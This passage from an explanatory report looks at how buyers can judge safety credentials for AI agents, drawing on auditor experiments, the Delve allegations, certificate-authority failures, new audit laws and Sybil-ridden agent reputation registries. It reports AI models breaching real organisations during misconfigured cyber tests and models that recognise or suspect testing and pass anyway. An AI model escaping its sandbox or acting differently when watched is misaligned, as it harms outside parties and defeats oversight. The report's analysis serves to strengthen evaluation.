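| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "within the limit" report | 1.5 | 7 |

The last row is calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. Under the usual system, 44 per cent of readings were really above the limit, and auditors passed about 65 per cent of those, so a clean report was about 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one. The changes raised that ratio to about 7. A buyer who knew only that a certified auditor had signed the report would not have known which ratio applied.

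Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants with changed audits, so the improvement came mostly from the new arrangements and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants with changed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11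 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, so the bonuses probably helped. But all the plants with changed audits got them at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. They estimate the cost of the whole package at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

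### What may not carry over to AI agents

Gujarat's regulator could require a plant to accept an auditor it hadn't chosen. Nobody has that power over suppliers' agents on the open internet. A large marketplace or an insurer could come close by charging every supplier a levy, assigning laboratories at random and turning away suppliers that refuse.

The colleges could repeat an auditor's measurement with the same equipment and expect a similar result. An agent's instructions may change within ten days, so a second laboratory would need access to the exact version the first one tested. Even then, testers may disagree about whether a reply was deceptive, and an agent that recognises tests could pass both times.

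Software tests are easier to check in some ways. A second laboratory can rerun many of them without travelling, and it can read the logs of the first test to see whether it took place. In Gujarat, the colleges had to infer from the readings that auditors had made them up.

The pollution results also depended on a regulator that fined plants, ordered closures and cut off their electricity. If nobody refuses to deal with agents that fail, better tests will give operators little reason to improve those agents. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

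### The allegations against Delve

A dispute that began in 2026 shows how hard it can be for a customer to tell a real audit from a fake one. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies obtain security certificates and reports. The best known of these in the United States is the SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls.

In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the startup of faking this process. DeepDelver is a pseudonym for someone who claims to work for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated with staff at others. The post relies on their experiences and on audit reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Its main allegations are:

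- Delve generated near-identical audit reports for its customers.
- Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms signed them.
- Delve's software offered customers ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that had never happened.
- More than 99 per cent of customers over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms.

Delve denied supplying fake evidence. It said that it provides templates, as its competitors do, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'", according to AIChief's *Delve accused of fake compliance deception*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Delve added that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also used. DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as further evidence,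 according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*.

TechCrunch also reported that malware had infected the open-source project of LiteLLM, a prominent Delve customer. LiteLLM makes an AI gateway, software that passes a company's requests to different AI models. The infection attracted attention because LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications, but it is weak evidence about Delve. A security certificate covers a company's controls and doesn't guarantee that its software will stay free of malware. If 1 per cent of properly audited companies and 2 per cent of badly audited ones suffered such an infection in a year, an infection would only double the odds that the audit was bad.

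In the latest reported outcome, around 3 April 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and asked Delve's founders to leave the programme. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly wrote that trust had broken down. By then Delve had also been accused of selling a customer's open-source software as its own, so Y Combinator's decision doesn't establish that the audit reports were false.

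The allegations about Delve, whether or not they are true, suggest checks that a buyer can make on any issuer. The buyer can compare the issuer's reports on several customers. Similar descriptions of standard controls are normal, since issuers use templates, but the samples the auditor inspected, the dates and the problems it found should differ. The buyer can also ask to see the raw test logs, which should be dated before the conclusions.

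The price is another check. DeepDelver recounts that Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay $30 an hour. A price can be low for innocent reasons, such as a discount to win a customer, but in Gujarat, audit prices below the cost of taking the measurements were a sign that auditors had not taken some of them.

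DeepDelver also writes that Delve told customers it had never failed an audit. If 10 per cent of applicants deserved to fail, an honest auditor would have a 0.003 per cent chance of passing 100 in a row. But many companies fix their problems before an audit ends, so the buyer should ask how many problems the auditor found as well as how many applicants failed.

### Honest issuers that make mistakes

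Better incentives don't help if a laboratory doesn't know how to test agents, and skilled staff can still write dishonest reports. Audit teams in Gujarat filed false reports even though they had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology.

The pattern of an issuer's errors can help show whether it is dishonest or incompetent. Careless measurements should be wrong in both directions, while dishonest ones favour the customer. Under the usual system, Gujarat's auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants emitted airborne particles at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. The repeat checks found only 19 per cent in that range. A laboratory whose scores cluster just above its pass mark deserves a closer look. It may be inflating scores, or operators may be improving their agents only until they pass, and repeating the tests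 can show which.

A mistake in a safety test can harm people outside the laboratory. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The outside firm Irregular ran tests in which models reached real companies. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

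Anthropic says the evaluations, which dated back to April, were misconfigured. That suggests a lack of competence rather than dishonesty, but it doesn't settle how the fault was divided between the testing firm and the developer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

A failure of this kind also casts doubt on the test results. If an agent can reach the real internet when its testers think it is in a sealed copy of it, the testers are not measuring what they meant to. A buyer should ask a laboratory how it isolates the agents it tests, how it would notice an escape, and how long it took to notice any past ones.

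### Developers that vouch for their own agents

Company X may publish its own safety results for the model behind the supplier's agent. Strausz treats a seller that certifies its own product as the extreme case of a captured certifier. Normally, a bribe loses some of its value because the parties have to disguise it, perhaps as a consulting contract, but nothing is lost when the seller and the certifier are the same company. His example is Sony Pictures, which invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a real newspaper. It was fined $325,000 for pretending the reviews were independent.

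In Strausz's model, a certifier that charges the best fee for sustaining honesty can stay honest if it values the next period at 0.74 or more of the current one when bribes lose half their value. If bribes lose none of their value, it needs at least 0.85. A developer with a large future business could still meet the higher threshold, so self-attestation isn't worthless. But buyers must be able to discover a lie, which is much harder with a safety claim about a model than with a claim about a film they have just watched.

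A developer's statement is most convincing when it goes against the developer's interest. For example, Anthropic's system cards disclosed signs that its models suspected they were being tested, which made its safety results look less reliable. A dishonest developer would have had little reason to publish that. The favourable results in the same system cards need more outside support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

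Embedded evaluators could see failed tests and unreleased versions that a visiting laboratory would miss. But Gujarat's auditors also had access to the plants, and that alone didn't make them honest. The pledges will be worth more if someone other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluators, and if the evaluators can publish their findings without the developer's permission.

Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time might become sympathetic to it. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, though their own experiment shows that changing the incentives can still make auditors more truthful. The researchers also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes time to learn. For an AI developer, that might mean a fixed term of several years that the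 developer can neither shorten nor renew.

Even good embedded evaluators would tell the manufacturer only about Company X's models, not about the supplier.

### Questions to put to an issuer

The manufacturer can ask the laboratory the following questions before relying on the safety credential. They apply equally to a developer that issues its own credentials.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Warning sign |
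|---|---|---|
| Who pays you, and when? | A contract with a fixed fee, due before the result | A fee due only after a pass, or consulting for the same supplier |
| Who chose you for this supplier? | A record of random assignment by a marketplace or insurer | The supplier chose, and won't state which other laboratories it tried |
| How much of your income comes from your largest customer? | Accounts that an outsider has checked | One supplier that the laboratory can't afford to lose |
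| Does your fee cover the test? | A price list, with the staff hours and computing time for each test | A price below the likely cost |
| How many applicants fail or withdraw? | Counts for every application, with the problems found | No failures, or no figures |
| Who wrote the conclusions, and when? | Dated raw logs and drafts | Conclusions older than the evidence, or the same findings for different agents |
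| Who repeats your tests? | An outside firm's results for a random sample, including disagreements | Only the laboratory's own staff review its work |
| What has gone wrong in your tests? | Incident reports that show when the laboratory noticed and whom it told | No known incidents and no way of detecting them |
| What happened to certificates that proved false? | A public list of withdrawals, with reasons and dates | The laboratory has never withdrawn one |

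The question about income matters because an agency is more likely to inflate the ratings of its most important customers, according to Bolton and colleagues. They cite evidence that agencies rated large sellers of complex products more favourably.

If the laboratory will answer only one of these questions, the buyer should ask for the results of repeat tests. A dishonest laboratory can invent most of the other evidence, but it can't easily control what an independent firm finds in a sample the laboratory didn't choose. The buyer also needs to know who selected and paid that firm.

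## Finding out who vouches for the issuer

If an outside firm repeats a sample of the laboratory's tests, the buyer has to trust that firm. An accreditation body may have approved the firm, but the buyer has probably never heard of that body either. This leads to a regress, because every party that vouches for another needs someone to vouch for it.

Each signature shows only that a higher party approved a lower one, so adding another still leaves someone at the top whom nobody has vouched for. The checking ends when the buyer accepts a party for reasons outside the chain, such as a law, past dealings or the business that party would lose by cheating. Engineers call this party a root.

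A higher body's approval gives the buyer some evidence about the laboratory's improper-issue rate, c, but only if the body refuses or removes laboratories that skip tests. The approval is not evidence about the supplier's agent.

### Where the chain can stop

| Root | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A public accreditor | A government body, or one it authorises, examines issuers | Its rules change slowly, and its mistakes affect every issuer it approved |
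| A trust list | A platform or state publishes the issuers it accepts, and for which claims | The buyer inherits the list keeper's interests, such as a marketplace's wish for more sellers |
| Several independent roots | The buyer wants approval from at least two | Honest suppliers pay twice, and somebody has to check that the roots really are independent |
| The buyer's own list | The buyer examines each issuer itself | The work is slow, and the buyer turns away good issuers it hasn't examined |

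If a buyer checks only whether a laboratory is on a list, a credential can be much weaker evidence than the average laboratory would suggest. Suppose a list contains ten laboratories of equal size, nine of which pass 1 per cent of applicants unchecked, while the tenth passes 50 per cent. If all operators choose a laboratory at random, a credential from the list has a likelihood ratio of about 12. But operators of unsound agents will look for the tenth laboratory, and if they all use it, the ratio falls to 1.9. The buyer can avoid this by recording which laboratory signed each credential and estimating c separately for each one.

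### DigiNotar and the web's list of roots

The web has used trust lists for decades. A website sends a visitor's browser a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority states that a key belongs to that website's domain. The browser comes with a list of root authorities that its maker accepts. In 2011, any authority on the list could issue a certificate for almost any domain, and most browsers would accept it.

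DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority with about 50 employees. It also issued certificates for the Dutch government, under the state's own root. It collapsed within three months:

1. An intruder broke into its systems in June 2011. On 20 June its parent company, VASCO, published a press release calling its certificates "among the most reliable in the field". DigiNotar had detected an incident the day before, although VASCO later dated the detection of the intrusion to 19 July.
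2. On 10 July the intruder issued a certificate covering Google's domains. The known total of false certificates eventually reached at least 531, including some for Yahoo, Mozilla and the Tor Project. DigiNotar did not tell the public about the break-in.
3. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran, by posing as Google to its users. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT later identified 300,000 Iranian Gmail users as the main target.
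4. The false certificate came to light on 28 August. Google's browser, Chrome, could recognise it because Google had built a list of the correct keys for its own domains into the browser.
5. Around 29 August, browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists. Apple took until 9 September to update its Mac computers and until 13 October to update iPhones.
6. At the request of the Dutch authorities, browser makers at first spared the certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the state's root. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder on those machines too. On 3 September the government withdrew its assurance and took over DigiNotar's operations, and browser makers blocked these certificates as well.
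7. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

Browser makers rejected DigiNotar's genuine certificates along with the false ones, because the company could not guarantee that it had revoked every false certificate. Its innocent customers, including the national vehicle registry and DigiD, the system that Dutch citizens use to log in to public services, had to get new certificates from other authorities. The government temporarily kept control of DigiNotar's part of the state system so that they could switch in an orderly way. An honest supplier would be in the same position if the laboratory that issued its credentials lost accreditation. A buyer would be right to stop accepting the laboratory's credentials, but the lost accreditation would not be evidence against the supplier.

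Approval by the state and the browser makers had neither prevented the break-in nor revealed it. Chrome detected the false certificate because Google already knew which keys were its own, but other domain owners did not have this protection.

### Public logs of certificates

Certificate Transparency gives other domain owners a similar chance to spot false certificates. Engineers began work on it in 2011, after the DigiNotar attack, and Google launched the first log in March 2013. It works in five steps:

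1. A certificate authority prepares a draft certificate, marked so that browsers will reject it, and sends it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, currently 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough receipts. Chrome wants two for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one.
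5. Domain owners, or monitoring services they use, watch the logs for certificates that they never requested.

Each log combines the hashes of its entries into a single hash that it signs and publishes. If the operator later deletes or alters an entry, the published hash no longer matches, and anyone who kept a copy can prove it. The browser maker still decides which logs to accept, so the regress remains. But a log's customers need to trust it less than they would need to trust an issuer, because outsiders can check much of its work.

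A log relies on somebody recognising false entries, since it doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate or show whether a logged claim is true. This works for web certificates because a domain owner knows which certificates it ordered and has a strong interest in finding any others.

A log of agent credentials would therefore help much more with the manufacturer's "created by Company X" credential than with its "passed a safety test" credential. If a thief stole Company X's key and used it to sign the first credential for a fraudster's agent, Company X would see an entry in the log that it had never issued. If the laboratory falsely signed the second, only the laboratory and the supplier would know it was false, and both would gain from it. The buyer who will lose the deposit could not tell the entry from a genuine one.

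Outsiders could still spot suspicious patterns in the log. For example, a laboratory with three testers that signed 400 passes in a week would need to explain how it did so many tests. If the log also included the register of attempts described earlier, outsiders could count the tests that never led to a pass. The drawback is some loss of privacy. Certificate logs have made the names of companies' internal systems searchable, and a log of agent tests could show competitors which agents a company is about to launch.

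### Why browser makers punish issuers and customers don't

In 2015, Google found in the public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for Google's domain without permission. Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google required every Symantec certificate issued from 1 June 2016 to appear in the logs. After further problems, it announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop accepting certificates from Symantec's existing systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert that year, and Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

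Symantec's customers had little reason to act first. A website owner needs a certificate that browsers accept, and one from a careless authority works as well as one from a careful authority until a browser maker stops accepting it. Suppliers that buy safety credentials are in the same position. Pressure on issuers has to come from whoever decides which credentials to accept on behalf of many buyers, such as a marketplace, a payment network or a company whose buying agents many firms use.

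Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days but phased out Symantec over more than a year. One reason is that DigiNotar had an intruder in its systems and could not account for all its certificates. Symantec's size also mattered, because rejecting all its certificates overnight would have cut visitors off from a large part of the web. If a laboratory had tested half of all agents, its credentials would probably be phased out slowly too.

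### Lists of issuers that an agent can read

A buying agent needs a list that software can use. *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (Johnson Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for one. A W3C community group published the specification, but it isn't a W3C standard, and its text labels it experimental and not fit for production.

In this format, the list is a signed credential. Each entry names a recognised organisation, the action it may perform (such as issuing), and a template for the credentials it may issue. In one example, a learning commission recognises a university for bachelor's degrees and a college for associate degrees. An accreditor could recognise the manufacturer's laboratory for prompt-injection tests but not for tests of honest dealing. The template restricts only the form of a credential, so checking against it would show whether a laboratory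 had signed the wrong type of claim, but not whether a claim of the right type was false.

The supplier's agent can present the list together with its own credential, so the buyer doesn't have to contact the list keeper and reveal the deal. But the supplier will naturally present a version that still lists its laboratory. The printed examples are valid for five years and have no field for checking revocation, so a buyer making a large payment should fetch a fresh copy.

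Anyone may publish such a list, even an individual. Johnson Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that a malicious list could spread quickly from one party to the next, and that a buyer can't treat a peer's acceptance of a list as evidence that it is valid. In two of their three examples, the learning commission is the named issuer, but the signing key belongs to a different organisation, called "accreditor". This is presumably a slip, but in a real list, the buyer's software should reject the signature unless it can confirm that the commission authorised that key.

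### Trust zones and the two-audit rule

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes NANDA, an index for finding agents that has no single root. Different authorities would govern their own trust zones, for example within a company, an industry or a region. Each zone would set its own rules for issuing and revoking credentials. Zones could also cross-sign, meaning that one zone's authority signs a statement accepting another zone's credentials.

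Each buyer would choose its own policy. It could accept only the authorities on its own list, consult reputation scores for issuers, or require "at least two independent audits". Requiring two audits can be powerful if the laboratories work independently, but a second audit that copies the first adds no evidence. Software can count two signatures from two zones, but it usually can't tell whether both laboratories bought their results from the same contractor. The rule also burdens honest suppliers, because if each test passes 95 per cent of sound agents, about one in ten will fail at least one of the two on the first try.

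Cross-signing lets a supplier in one industry sell to a buyer in another without being tested again. The buyer then depends on a zone it may never have examined, and on any others that zone accepts. The buyer can limit this dependence by following only one cross-signature and accepting it only for the type of claim it needs.

### One chain from the agent to the root

cheqd's *Issue Verifiable Credentials to AI Agent*, a guide from a company that runs a credential network, contains a chain that a buyer could follow. The example uses a test network, and the agent in it is called "ChatGPT-4 Turbo". A buyer would check it from the bottom up:

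1. The buyer uses a nonce to make the agent prove that it holds the key named in the credential.
2. The buyer verifies the issuer's signature on the credential.
3. A field called `parentAccreditation` points to the document that accredits the issuer. The buyer checks that this document is still valid, names this issuer and covers this type of credential. In the example, its address is under the issuer's own identifier, so the buyer must also check that somebody else signed it.
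4. A field called `rootAuthorization` points to the root's document. If other bodies stand between the issuer and the root, the buyer repeats the third step for each of them.
5. The buyer looks for the root on a list that it already had before the agent made contact.

The first four steps prove very little without the fifth. A fraudster can create a root, an accreditor and an issuer, have each sign for the next, and give the buyer a chain in which every signature is valid.

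A genuine chain doesn't make the credential's claims sound. The example gives the agent's safety rating as "ISO 42001 Certified", but ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, not for how an agent behaves. The example also names an "AI Ethics Board" as the certification authority, but that name is only text inside the credential. The chain leads to whoever accredited the issuer, not to the board. The example is meant only to show developers the format. Still, software that checked only the chain would accept a real credential with the same faults.

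### What the law provides in late 2026

Several new laws deal with who may audit AI, but most of the audits concern developers. A clean audit of Company X would show that the company follows its safety procedures, but not how an agent's supplier has configured an agent that runs on one of Company X's models.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who vouches for the auditor or issuer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
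| California AB 1405 | Audits of internal controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody; the state lists auditors without endorsing them | Enacted; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Assessments of the risks of AI systems and models | A state agency, using criteria it will publish | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers' compliance with the law | The developer hires the auditor, subject to independence rules | Enacted; audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
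| EU AI Act | Some high-risk AI systems | National authorities designate "notified bodies" | In force, but with the high-risk duties postponed |
| White House accord | Six companies' internal controls | No legal requirement | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| China and Estonia | Identities of individual agents | The state | China has issued codes; Estonia plans to |

California enacted both of its laws on 9 September 2026. From 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must describe its methods and list any accreditations it holds. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Its reports must state what it could not assess. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove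 an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

The state doesn't examine an auditor's competence before registering it, and must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. An auditor could then truthfully advertise itself as "registered with the State of California", but a buyer could easily take this to mean that the state had checked its competence. The law probably wouldn't cover a voluntary safety test of a supplier's sales agent, unless some state law required the controls being tested.

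SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and whether the companies they assess control them. Those companies can pay them market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, considering factors such as false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. No developer or operator has to use one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. Because SB 813 covers systems as well as models, a designated organisation could in principle assess the supplier's whole agent.

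Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, which train the most powerful models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and that violations of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written while the law was still a bill.

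*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check whether companies follow their own published frameworks. *Public Act 104-0538*, from the Illinois General Assembly, defines such a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, and the audit would not cover a missing shipment of parts.

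Under the EU AI Act, an authority in each member state examines and designates notified bodies, and the European Commission publishes the list. This is a full accreditation system, but providers of most types of high-risk system may assess themselves, and a purchasing or sales agent would usually not count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The White House accord provides for an external auditor at each of the six signatory companies, but the Associated Press (2026) described it as a deal to "self-police".

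Only the Chinese and Estonian schemes cover individual agents. China aims for a "closed-loop system" with one identity framework for all agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. A state is a natural root for identity because it already keeps registers of people and companies. Banks may become another root. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit (FinCEN) and four other regulators allowed banks to accept verifiable credentials when checking customers' identities, Biometric Update reports. A manufacturer could reasonably trust a bank's statement about who owns the supplier, but it would still need another root for safety tests.

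### Arguments over a central authority

Supporters of central authorities point to accountability. A state can compel an auditor to hand over records, fine it and bar it from working, and a wronged buyer knows where to complain. The Dutch government was able to take over DigiNotar's operations and move its customers elsewhere, which no loose network of trust lists could have done. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors and argued that business would not work without financial auditors.

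The California Chamber of Commerce replied at the same hearing that the register was premature. It argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a register would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. The objection is a good one against treating the register as a seal of quality, but it is weaker against having a register, because a public list with a complaints procedure helps buyers find out which auditors have misbehaved even before anyone agrees on what a good audit is.

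Central authorities can also keep newcomers out. California's Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the AB 1405 scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a new laboratory with five staff and a better test might not be able to. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and doesn't require them to cover all of it.

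An authority can also be captured by the companies under assessment, which have more time and money to spend on influencing it than buyers do. SB 813 requires its working groups to include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology but have an interest in easy criteria. An earlier version of the bill granted civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That protection could be worth millions to a developer, far more than the $45,000 at which cheating became profitable for the laboratory in the earlier example. Companies have much less to gain under the enacted law, which makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't let it decide the outcome.

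The argument about a single point of failure is less one-sided than it sounds. Suppose each root has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, and break-ins are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance per year that an attacker can create credentials the buyer accepts |
|---|---|
| One central root | 1% |
| Twenty roots, any one of which is enough | 18% |
| Twenty roots, with approval from two needed | 1.7% |

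The web in 2011 resembled the second row, so the attacker had to break into only one authority, DigiNotar. Having many roots made a successful attack more likely, but it also kept most websites working when one authority failed. With a single root, a break-in is less likely but leaves every honest supplier without a usable credential. Requiring approval from two roots keeps the risk of a successful attack almost as low as with a single root, and a supplier approved by three could lose one and still trade.

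A central authority is therefore easier to justify for the supplier's legal identity, which a state register can settle, than for safety tests, where experts still disagree about what to measure. For the safety credential, the manufacturer would do better to keep a short list of roots it has examined and require two of them for large deposits. It should also find out whether each root has ever removed a laboratory and how long that took.

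## Building a reputation from many attestations

Neither of the supplier's credentials describes how it has treated earlier customers. If the buyer asks for that evidence, the supplier might point to a public page where 400 customers have rated its agent an average of 97 out of 100. Each rating is an attestation, and an agent's reputation is what others infer from such attestations and from records of its past conduct. The buyer has probably never heard of these customers, and it can't examine all 400 the way it would examine one laboratory.

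Whoever turns ratings into a reputation has to decide which attesters to count, how much weight to give each one, and whether to produce one score or several.

### Which ratings to count, and how heavily

Suppose 303 accounts have rated the supplier. Three belong to manufacturers the buyer knows, and two of the three report that their parts never arrived. The other 300 belong to strangers, who all praise the supplier. The share of good ratings is 99.3 per cent (301 of 303) if every account counts equally, but 33 per cent (one of three) if only the manufacturers count.

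Weights allow something in between. The usual formula multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. If each known firm has a weight of 100 and each stranger a weight of 1, the supplier scores 400 / 600, or 67 per cent. A marketplace might instead weight ratings by the value of the order, so that a rating for a box of screws counts for less than one for a machine. No weighting helps if the 300 strangers are one person, just as a second laboratory's signature adds nothing if that laboratory copied the first one's report.

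A single score can also hide a poor record on the type of order the buyer wants to place. Suppose the supplier has delivered all 380 of its small orders, which required no deposit. It has also taken deposits of more than €10,000 on 20 large orders, and sent nothing for 12 of them. It has delivered 388 of its 400 orders, or 97 per cent, but only 40 per cent of those like the manufacturer's. Separate claims for each type of task avoid this problem but leave less evidence for each. Even if all 20 large orders had arrived, the true rate of non-delivery for such orders could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

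### What ERC-8004 records

The largest attempt at a public reputation system for agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls the entries. An early draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), presented the standard as a way for agents to deal with each other without already trusting each other. The registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026.

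| Registry | What it records | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner, and a link to a file that describes it | That the agent exists or works as described |
| Reputation | A reviewer's rating, up to two tags for what it measures, and an optional link to more detail | That the reviewer ever dealt with the agent |
| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and the checker's verdict | That the checker is competent or honest |

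A reviewer in this system is an address, an account that anyone can create for free by generating a new pair of keys. In early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the customer to rate it. A later version kept this step but acknowledged that it only partly reduces spam, because an operator can authorise its own Sybil identities. The step also gives the agent some control over who may complain. The registries now in use have dropped it, so anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and the operators that the owner has authorised.

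The registries have grown quickly. *Web3 × AI Agents*, a 2025 survey that Shen, Zhang and colleagues have since updated, counted 530,266 registered identities on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number above 550,000 by October.

### Who writes the ratings

Many of those identities are empty. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch until 13 May 2026, and found no working validation registry on any of them.

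| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

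Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where reviewers got their funds. An address normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating. The researchers identified who first sent that currency to each reviewer, traced it back through earlier senders, and flagged reviewers whose funds came from the same source. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains who shared a source.

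A common funding source suggests, but doesn't prove, that one person controls the addresses. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as sources, but an exchange that pays out from an ordinary account could still link customers who have never met. The method can also miss fraud, because a careful attacker can fund each address from a different source. Xiong and colleagues therefore call the groups "candidate" campaigns.

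The reviewers' behaviour makes coincidence unlikely in the largest groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never did anything again. Because the main method excludes such contracts, these 80 may not be among the flagged 90.6 per cent. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all those there.

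This may not all have been fraud. Where an agent had ratings from both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ones typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An attacker could be trying to lower its rivals' scores, but a platform that automatically rates agents would produce a similar pattern. The distinction matters little to a buyer, since in either case the ratings would not come from independent customers.

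A second test, which doesn't depend on who funded whom, supports the same conclusion. Many agents charge through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments, usually in a digital dollar called USDC. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of USDC transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The test misses customers who paid some other way. It also counts reviewers as paying customers even if they paid someone other than the agent they rated.

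### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions a score must meet to be reliable when others may be trying to manipulate it. They conclude that the registries meet none of them.

1. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and marks out of 100. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were amounts of revenue. The standard allows this on purpose. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists uptime, response time in milliseconds and cumulative revenue among the things a rating can record.
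2. A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score at will.
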